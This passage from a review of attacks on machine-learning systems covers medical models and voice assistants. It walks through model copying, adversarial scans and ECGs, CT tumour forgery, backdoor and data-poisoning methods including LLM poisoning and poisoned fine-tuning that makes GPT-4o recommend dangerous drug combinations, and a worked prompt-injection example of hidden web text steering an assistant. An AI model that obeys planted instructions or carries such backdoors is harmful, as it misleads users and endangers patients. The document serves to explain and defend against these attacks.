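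Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied a model that continues a patient's history as a series of medical codes. They removed codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis and checked whether the model added the diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. It never did when given only a patient's age. When given the first 50 codes, it added a mental health condition that often for 202 patients. Of these, 72% had such a condition, compared with about 6% of patients overall.

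A good doctor might also have made many of these predictions. The model predicted HIV for one patient whose record showed a very low count of a certain immune cell, which is a reasonable inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls, which is harder to explain. The researchers propose changing the patient's age and treating a large change in the prediction as a sign of memorisation. That test isn't conclusive, because many illnesses do depend on age.

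*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge could not help predict the label, so a model that did better than chance must have retained something about that patient. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model trained on 228,508 patients scored 0.549 for those patients and 0.5 for others. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1. In a separate test without the labels, the first model produced a depression diagnosis no more often for depressed patients in its training data than for other depressed patients. The prompts in that test were very short, so an attacker with more information might have done better.

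These results are compatible with the Yale study. The Yale model was about 160 times as large as Stibbe and colleagues' model and learned from free text that included names. Stibbe and colleagues trained theirs only on codes, from more than 20 times as many patients. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, and Li and colleagues did find more memorisation in larger models.

### Copying a model

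An attacker may want the model itself instead of the records behind it. Florian Tramèr and others showed in 2016 that customers could copy some commercial models by querying them. If a logistic regression with three features reports an exact probability *p*, each answer gives one equation, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *b*. Only the three weights and the constant *b* are unknown, so four well-chosen queries are enough to find them. The attacker needs more queries if the model gives rounded probabilities or only yes-or-no answers. Larger models are harder to copy, but Goh and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to partly reconstruct hospitals' own models this way. A fraudster with a copy of a bank's filter could look for ways past it without using up stolen cards.

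### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases. Let *A* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

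A smaller *ε* gives more protection. At *ε* = 1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. An attacker who starts out 1% sure that someone is a member can become at most 2.7% sure, whatever the attack. At *ε* = 5 the limit is 60%, which is weak protection. Developers usually achieve such a guarantee by capping each record's influence at every training step and adding random noise.

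The noise makes the model less accurate, and in medicine that can harm patients. Fredrikson and colleagues built private versions of the warfarin model and tested them in simulated clinical trials. With *ε* at 1 or below, the attacker could no longer infer the genes accurately. But for values up to 5, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk with the usual fixed starting dose, which uses no personal data.

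Those methods date from 2014, but Jebreel and Sánchez still say that differential privacy unavoidably reduces accuracy and that this limits its use in practice. They favour ordinary precautions against overfitting and, where possible, starting from a model already trained on a large general dataset. Both weakened the attack in their tests, and starting from an existing model also improved accuracy. Neither guarantees privacy, so a hospital that relies on them can't rule out that a better attack would reveal more.

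## Altered scans, heart traces and voice commands, 2013 to 2026

A thief trying to get past a payment filter can change only a few details of a payment, but someone who can edit a medical image can change all of its thousands or millions of pixels. Each change can be too small for a person to notice, and together they can reverse a model's answer.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that slight changes to an image could cause errors in networks that recognise objects and handwritten digits. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, a program looked for the smallest change *r* that made the network give *x* + *r* the label *l*. It found a nearly invisible change for every image they tried. The network labelled every photograph in one altered set an ostrich. The researchers named such images adversarial examples.

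Random noise has a much weaker effect than calculated changes. Noise that made digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while calculated changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some images altered to fool one network also fooled others, including networks trained on different images.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much faster attack. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the whole change in one step:

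*η* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

- *x* is the image, as a list of pixel values, and *y* is its correct label.
- *θ* stands for the model's parameters.
- *J* is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is.
- ∇ₓ*J* is the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each pixel.
- "sign" keeps only the direction of each effect, +1 or −1.
- *ε* is the size of the change to each pixel.
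- *η* is the resulting pattern, which the attacker adds to the image.

Suppose a simple skin model multiplies each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. A total above 0 means "malignant". The image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a harmless mole scores −0.4. The attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each of the others by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, but all 10,000 together add 1, which raises the score to 0.6 and changes the result to "malignant". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01.

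In general, the score moves by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of pixels. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes no more than before. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like one for the same thing to happen. In one test, their method made a network misread 89.4% of altered digits.

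The method was designed for speed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that taking several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient each time gives better results. Most of the medical experiments use a version of this called projected gradient descent (PGD).

### Images of eyes, chests and skin

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three models, similar to leading published ones, to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in photographs of moles. They attacked each model with invisible PGD changes and with a visible patch designed to work on any image. In the black-box tests, they developed the attack on a separately trained model of the same design. The table shows how often the models were right.

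| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Knowing the model's design gives an attacker a big advantage. In medicine, attackers could often realistically have this knowledge, because most successful published systems adapted one of a few publicly available networks.

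In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) considered who might want to carry out such attacks. They pointed to insiders in the US billing system, where some doctors already bill insurers for more expensive services than they provided. For example, an insurer might pay for removing a mole only if a model confirms that it looks like melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might first send in pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer started checking whose moles they were, the dermatologist could make invisible changes to the right patient's picture instead. Borderline moles would be the safest choice because experts disagree about them. The dermatologist would not have to break into any system, since supplying the pictures is part of the job.

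The motive is plausible, but the opportunity was hypothetical at the time. Finlayson wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models to approve anything. Insurers did use machine learning on billing codes, and doctors were already trying different combinations of codes to see which got paid.

### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line, and some watches can now take one. The usual projected gradient descent (PGD) attack leaves square steps in the line that no heart would produce. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) avoided these steps by averaging each point of the change made to the ECG with its neighbours and searching for the most damaging smooth change.

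The attack targeted a network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms. It changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test traces the network had originally read correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with the originals and on average judged that 246.5 still showed the same condition. When asked to pick out the altered trace in a pair, they were right 95% of the time with the older method but only 62% with the smooth method, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

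Some of the attacks caused the network to classify atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, as normal. Han and colleagues also added random noise to one successful example 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and the network still misclassified all 1,000 new traces. An attacker doesn't need to produce one exact pattern, but this attack requires full access to the model and a way to change the recording before it reaches the model. Doctors are harder to fool this way because they rely on coarser features, such as the time between beats, which small changes hardly affect.

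### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while training it. At each step, a program makes adversarial examples against the current version and trains the model to give the correct answers for them. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mix of the losses on ordinary and altered images:

½ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + ½ *J*(*θ*, *x* + *η*, *y*)

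Adversarial training reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise barely helped, leaving the error rate at 86% to 90%. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its confidence still averaged 81%.

Adversarial training is only a partial defence because it prepares a model for the kinds of attack its developers used to train it. Han and colleagues warn that it won't protect against attack methods invented later. It also tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary images.

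Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, investigated the reason for this loss. They altered medical images so that a model gave each one a randomly chosen label, then trained a second model on the altered images and those labels. To a doctor, these would have looked like ordinary images with the wrong diagnoses. On unaltered images with correct labels, the second model still scored 59% for tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 82% for pneumonia on chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%). It could only have learned from the faint patterns that the attack had added, so these patterns carry real information about the diagnosis. A model trained to ignore them becomes harder to fool but loses that information.

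On five kinds of medical image, ordinary models were right at most 0.04% of the time under attack, while adversarially trained models were right 57% to 74% of the time. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.6% to 76.1% for tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% for eye scans. At those rates, it would reduce total errors on eye scans only if attackers altered at least one scan in eight, which is far more than any hospital is likely to face.

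A better argument for adversarial training is that it can make models more accurate on poor-quality images. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the eye scans, added noise or degraded them in other ways, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped to 27.7%, while the adversarially trained model scored 60.9%. A clinic with old or varied scanners might therefore benefit even if nobody attacked its system. But the images were only 32 pixels wide, and training the ordinary models on degraded images, which the researchers did not do, might have narrowed the gap.

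### Newer imaging models

Larger and more versatile models have the same weakness. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested models that answer questions about medical images. Those with ordinary medical training did well on unaltered images, but their accuracy fell to about 25% under a PGD attack. Adversarially trained versions remained much more accurate under attack.

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) studied large models that developers use as a base for many tissue-slide tools. A single faint noise pattern disrupted several of these models, including on kinds of slides not used to create it, so an attacker would not have to calculate a new change for each patient. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used an image generator to make realistic alterations to X-rays instead of adding noise. Adversarial training helped here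 too, and helped more as the share of altered images in the training data rose.

Models also fail on poor images that nobody has tampered with. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested models on 40 kinds of image degradation. Specialised medical models lost less than 20% of their performance at answering questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model from 2025, lost 54%. A hospital that noticed a run of strange errors would have good reason to suspect a scanner problem before an attack.

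### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) changed what a lung scan showed, whereas an adversarial example still shows the truth to a doctor who looks at it. The attack used generative adversarial networks (GANs), each a pair of networks in which one makes fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so that the fakes improve. The software cut a small cube out of the scan, erased the middle and used a GAN to fill it in to match the surrounding tissue. A GAN trained on cubes with large nodules added tumours, while another trained on cubes with only tiny harmless nodules removed them.

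Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that 60 were fakes. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A prizewinning cancer-detection model misclassified all 30 scans with added tumours and 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

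The radiologists then read another 20 scans after learning about the attack. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones, according to one set of figures in the paper, or 70% and 90% according to another. They also mistook some real tumours for fakes, so a warning can make doctors doubt real evidence and still leave them poor at spotting forgeries.

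The attack deceives people as well as models because it replaces the evidence that both rely on. This makes it more like a forged letter in a patient's file than an adversarial example. It also differs from instructions written into an image for a language model to follow. Adversarial training wouldn't help, because a model that reports a tumour in the altered scan is reading it correctly. Nor would a second opinion from a doctor who looked at the same file.

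To prove that a scan is unchanged, Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner add a digital signature, a code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The standard format for medical images already supports signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital imaging network use them. With one hospital's permission, they secretly connected a small device to its CT scanner and intercepted and altered scans, which the network sent without encryption. The software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encryption was "not common practice".

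A signature or stored fingerprint of an image file protects only against changes made after the image is taken. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues point out that an eye doctor could stick a calculated patch on the camera lens, and the device would then certify a misleading image.

### Would an attacker choose a simpler method?

Anyone who can alter scans on a hospital's network could probably also delete them, lock them for ransom or change the written reports. When asked in 2019 whether adversarial attacks, the subject of his own work, were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, Finlayson answered "Nowhere close!" He thought people were unlikely to use them to hurt patients, and noted that hackable pacemakers had existed for more than a decade but few people had felt motivated to attack them.

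This objection is convincing for outsiders who want to cause damage or collect a ransom, but less so for someone who needs the tampering to go unnoticed. Mirsky and colleagues tested a cruder method, using software to paste real tumours into healthy scans. A radiologist who knew to look for fakes identified all ten, because the edges and noise didn't match. Swapping in another patient's entire scan would avoid those flaws, but X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so an insurer could compare them with the patient's earlier ones.

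Dishonest insiders also have simpler options that need no calculation. A dermatologist can take ten photographs of a mole and send the one that looks worst, or turn the camera until the model gives the desired answer. This would be very hard to prove, and Finlayson expected many doctors to be more comfortable with it than with sending obviously fake images.

There is still little sign of calculated attacks on medical images outside research. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that none had been found in health care, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* still described malicious use as theoretical in August 2026. None of the other medical studies discussed here reports an attack on a real patient. As with payment fraud, successful attacks could go unrecorded, especially because few hospitals keep a signed original for comparison.

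### Commands that people can't hear

Attacks on voice assistants exploit the microphone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, sent spoken commands as ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear. If *m*(*t*) is the recorded command and *f* is a frequency above 20 kHz, the attacker plays (1 + *m*(*t*)) cos(2π*ft*). A perfect microphone would pass this on unchanged, and the device would filter it out. Real microphones also produce a small amount of the signal's square:

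(1 + *m*(*t*))² cos²(2π*ft*) = ½(1 + *m*(*t*))² + ½(1 + *m*(*t*))² cos(4π*ft*)

The first part contains *m*(*t*) at its normal pitch. The second part is still ultrasound, and the filter removes it, so the assistant receives an ordinary spoken command that nobody in the room has heard.

The researchers tested 16 kinds of device with assistants including Siri and Alexa. They switched a phone to airplane mode, manipulated an Audi's navigation system and made an iPhone start a video call, which could let an attacker spy on a room. Distance was the main limitation. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a similar attack worked from more than three metres on an Android phone and more than two on an Amazon Echo. Later researchers reached about 7.6 metres using 61 speakers, but walls and windows shorten the range.

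*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) showed that a laser can send voice commands to phones and smart speakers. The devices' microphones respond to the beam as if it were sound, so varying its brightness in the pattern of a spoken command has the same effect as speaking. A 5-milliwatt laser, about as powerful as a laser pointer, was enough for many smart speakers, while phones and tablets needed about 60 milliwatts. The attack worked at up to 110 metres, the longest distance the researchers could safely test, and from another building through a closed window.

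The attacker needs a clear view of the microphone, and from there can usually also see the device's lights, which show whether it has accepted the command. If the laser is infrared, the beam is invisible. The researchers showed that an attacker could open garage doors and smart locks, shop at the owner's expense, and unlock and start some cars linked to the owner's account.

In both attacks, the assistant recognises the command correctly but accepts commands from anyone it can hear, so more accurate speech recognition would not solve the problem. Devices can look for signs of ultrasound, and *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a detector that identified inaudible commands with 99% accuracy. It relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound, so it might not detect a laser. Requiring a PIN for locks and purchases would help against both attacks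 if the device limits wrong guesses, but Sugawara and colleagues found that some systems allowed unlimited attempts.

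## Corrupted training data, 2017 to 2026

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to give a model a weakness, unlike adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses that training left by accident. It can make a model less accurate for everyone or plant a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered customers who pay an outside company to train a model, or who download a finished model and adapt it. Such customers would probably test the model before using it, so a malicious supplier has to produce one that passes. The method has four steps:

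1. The attacker picks a trigger that ordinary images don't contain, such as a small yellow square.
2. The attacker copies some of the training images and adds the trigger to the copies.
3. The attacker gives the copies a false label and puts them in the training data.
4. Training proceeds as usual. The trigger predicts the false label very reliably, so the network learns it as one more useful pattern.

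Gu and colleagues corrupted the training data of a network that recognises US road signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87% and 90%, depending on the trigger, compared with 90% for a network trained on clean data. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

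A customer who tests the model on ordinary images won't find the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to calculate anything to use the backdoor. In a hospital, a small mark in the corner of a scan might be enough to activate it.

Adapting the model to a new task weakened the backdoor without removing it. The researchers took a network trained on US traffic signs that gave a random wrong label when the trigger was present, and retrained its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% respectively. When the attacker first amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

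### Warfarin doses and interest rates

Poisoning can do harm without a trigger. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) attacked linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They used the warfarin records that Fredrikson and colleagues had used, and loan records from the lending platform Lending Club, from which the model predicted interest rates.

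Suppose a clinic has eight patients. Four have a certain genetic variant and need 20 mg of warfarin a week, and the other four need 40 mg. A regression on that one feature predicts each group's average dose. An attacker adds a fake patient with the variant who supposedly needs 70 mg, and one without it who supposedly needs 5 mg. The model now recommends 30 mg for patients with the variant and 33 mg for the rest, so all eight real patients get the wrong dose.

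With more features, the attacker has to search for the most damaging fake records. Jagielski and colleagues wrote the problem as

maximise *W*(*V*, *θ*(*P*)) over *P*, where *θ*(*P*) minimises *L*(*T* ∪ *P*, *θ*).

*T* is the set of real training records and *P* is the set of fake ones. *L* is the loss that training minimises, *θ*(*P*) is the resulting model, and *W* is that model's error on a set of real records *V*. The program creates the fake records by copying some real ones and changing each dose to the opposite extreme. It then adjusts the fake records to increase the error, retrains the model and repeats until the error stops growing.

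The researchers varied the share of fake training data from 4% to 20%. At 20%, the data included about 100 fake patients and about 470 real ones. The table shows the effect on two common kinds of regression, which differ in how they penalise large weights.

| Share of patients | Change in dose, ridge regression | Change in dose, LASSO regression |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | At least 32% | At least 37% |
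| 75% | At least 88% | At least 93% |
| 50% | At least 151% | At least 139% |
| 10% | At least 460% | At least 359% |

An increase of 139% would raise the median dose from 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. When 8% of the records were fake, the doses of half the patients still changed by at least 75%.

It is harder to judge how much harm the loan attack would do, because Jagielski and colleagues don't report how much any borrower's rate changed. With interest rates scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), this method of searching for fake records produced a mean squared error of up to 0.0376 in LASSO regression. The square root of that is 0.19, so the typical error was about a fifth of the range of rates. Some of that error was there before the attack, because a weighted sum already fitted the loan data poorly.

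A hospital would probably notice if most of its warfarin doses doubled, but a subtler attack might last longer. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that adding 2% fake records to the training data could cut the number of patients who received an acceptable warfarin dose by up to 22%.

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits the model, keeps only the records that fit best, refits the model to those, and repeats until the result stops changing. In the clinic example, the two fake patients have the largest errors, so TRIM drops them and the doses return to 20 and 40 mg. In the experiments, it kept the error within 1% of an unpoisoned model's. But TRIM requires an estimate of how many records are fake, and it selects records only by how well they fit. If a real patient with a rare condition needed 70 mg, TRIM might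 drop that record too.

### Medical misinformation in web text

An attacker could plausibly corrupt a fifth of a training set made up of a few hundred patient records, but not that share of the text used to train an LLM. However, much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can add to it.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) is a US health agency's notice of a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues. The researchers put AI-written false medical claims into a copy of the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. The team also showed that an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see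 it but a program collecting training text might. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%, but does not specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning.

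Alber and colleagues proposed checking the answers instead of the model. Their software compares the claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of harmful content. The review gives an F1 score of 85.7%. This score combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so the two figures imply that roughly one alarm in five was false.

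This check works regardless of how the error got into the model. It is better suited to general claims than to advice that is wrong only for a particular patient. For example, a graph that links ibuprofen to pain relief would not necessarily flag a recommendation of the drug for someone with kidney disease.

### How many documents does an attacker need?

Earlier studies of LLM poisoning assumed that attackers controlled a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

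Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters each. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data.

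The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured the result by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

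The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

These results don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a medical chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and teaching a model more complex behaviour might take more poisoned documents. In the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

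A false medical belief may also be harder to plant than a response to a secret phrase. Ordinary text never contains the phrase, so it doesn't train the model to respond differently, but it does contain many true claims about common drugs, which work against a false one. Alber and colleagues' share of 0.001% would be about 1,550 documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, six times as many as the gibberish attack needed. The two studies differ in too many ways to say whether the true claims explain the gap.

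### Fine-tuning attacks on medical models

Hospitals and their suppliers often fine-tune existing models, which requires far less data than training from scratch. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on 1,000 summaries of real hospital notes and tested them on another 200. In the poisoned training data, the example answers advised against COVID-19 vaccination, recommended a dangerous combination of ibuprofen and warfarin, or ordered unnecessary scans. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave each recommendation.

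| Recommendation | Before fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88% | 99.5% | 20% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1% | 0.5% | 60% |
| MRI scan | 30% | 45.5% | 97% |

The models also generated convincing reasons for the bad advice. On three standard sets of medical questions, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o mostly scored about as well as the clean ones. The largest gap was 6.5 percentage points, and one poisoned version scored slightly higher than its clean equivalent on all three sets.

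This attack needed a large share of poisoned data. The models in the table learned only from poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect grew with the poisoned share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of medical tasks. Another possible reason is that the attack had no secret trigger, so every clean example taught the model to give the opposite answer to the same kind of question. The attack is therefore more realistic for someone who controls the whole fine-tuning process than for someone who can only add a few records to the training data.

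Rewording the questions put to the model made the attack less effective. For GPT-4o, the success rate fell by an average of 43%, but by only 10% when the attacker had also used reworded questions in the fine-tuning. The poisoned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, another open Meta model, also had unusually large changes in their parameters. Hospitals would find it hard to test for poisoning this way, because they usually have no clean version of the same model for comparison.

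### Insiders, shared data and suppliers

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) analysed how poisoned data could get into health-care AI systems. The researchers consider insiders the most realistic threat. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff and research coordinators add to medical records as part of their jobs, so they could poison the data without access to the model or its code.

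In the main hypothetical example from Abtahi and colleagues, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients, and nobody discovers the cause for years. The evidence for the figure of 250 is weaker for images than for text. Abtahi and colleagues cite a later version of *BadNets* to support it, but the 2017 version reports poisoned images as a share of the data, 10% in one successful test, and does not show that a fixed number is enough however large the dataset is.

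In federated learning, corrupted data at one hospital can affect a model shared by many. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, which combines them. This protects privacy but prevents the other hospitals from inspecting the records behind a suspicious change. A dishonest participant can also alter the parameters directly, without faking any records.

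Suppliers could spread a backdoor even further. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned commercial model could affect 50 to 200 institutions. Free models carry a similar risk. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited an open model's parameters to make it spread misinformation on chosen subjects, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site. Building a model in-house doesn't avoid the problem, because hospitals usually start from somebody else's model and their own staff can still poison the data.

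Abtahi and colleagues also imagine an attacker paying 200 to 500 people to visit doctors and describe scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software would record the symptoms, and a hospital might later use the notes as training data. They estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000 but have low confidence in the scenario, which has no precedent. None of their scenarios describes a documented attack.

### Why a hospital might not notice

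Finding a group of fake patients, or a pattern of errors that affects one kind of patient, requires comparing many people's records. The main US and EU privacy laws, HIPAA and the GDPR, allow some of this analysis for security. But according to Abtahi and colleagues, most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. Comparing records between hospitals is even harder.

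Backdoors are also harder to detect statistically when they affect rare conditions. Suppose a hospital sees 20 cases of a rare cancer a year and its model normally misses 10% of them, or two. If a backdoor doubled that to four, one year's results would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because chance alone would produce four or more misses in about 13% of years. With 2,000 cases of a common disease, a rise from 200 misses to 400 would be unmistakable.

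Outcomes can also take years to appear. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that hospitals might need three to five years to detect manipulation of a model that allocates organs for transplant. If a backdoor affected a group that already received worse care, staff might blame the existing inequality and not look for an attack.

### Finding and removing poison

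Abtahi and colleagues think attackers have the advantage, since they need only a few hundred samples while a hospital has to protect every place where data enter. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage too, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Inspection helps most if the defender keeps the training data and knows where each record came from, but a hospital that buys a finished model may have neither the data nor that information.

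Such a hospital can still compare the model with others. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models from different suppliers, along with older versions of the same model, and investigating when they start to disagree about one group of patients. A backdoor in one supplier's model would stand out, but the method would probably miss poison in a dataset that all the suppliers had used. Doctors would also have to distinguish poisoning from hard cases and ordinary changes in medical practice. Nobody has tested the method in clinical use.

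*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that look up documents or act as agents. An attacker can use hidden instructions without waiting for anyone to train a model.

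## Prompt injection reaches consumer assistants, 2022 to 2026

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection just by putting a few sentences where a model will read them. The first targets were chatbots that could do little more than produce embarrassing text. By 2025, assistants could search their owners' email, open files and turn on the heating, so the same kind of attack could do much more harm.

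### One stream of text

An LLM predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. If *s* is the developer's instructions, *u* the user's request and *d* a document, the software joins them end to end and the model calculates

P(next token | *s* + *u* + *d*).

Developers can put markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give some parts priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them, with nothing outside the model to enforce the boundary.

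Suppose someone asks an assistant to read an online soup recipe and put the ingredients on a shopping list. The page's author has added a line in white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to put a garden gnome on the list too.

1. The assistant's software downloads the page and extracts the text. It ignores colour, so the white line comes through with the rest.
2. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page's text, and sends everything to the model.
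3. The model calculates a likely continuation. In its training, requests were usually followed by compliance, and the white line looks like one more request. The model produces a command to add leeks, potatoes, cream and a garden gnome.
4. Ordinary software carries out the command. It can check that the command is in the right format, but not which sentence led to the gnome.
5. The model tells the user that the list is ready.

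If the assistant could also send email, an instruction to forward a message would reach it the same way. Current models ignore many crude attempts like this one, but every model in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues was vulnerable to at least one attack.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

| Attack | Who writes the text | What the text overrides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
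| Direct prompt injection | The user | The developer's instructions | A customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | The user's request or the developer's instructions | A recipe page adds a gnome to the shopping list |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model's own safety rules | A user gets dangerous instructions by asking for them as part of a story |

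The user is the attacker in a direct injection and usually the victim of an indirect one. Indirect injection also takes less effort per victim, since one web page can affect everyone whose assistant reads it.

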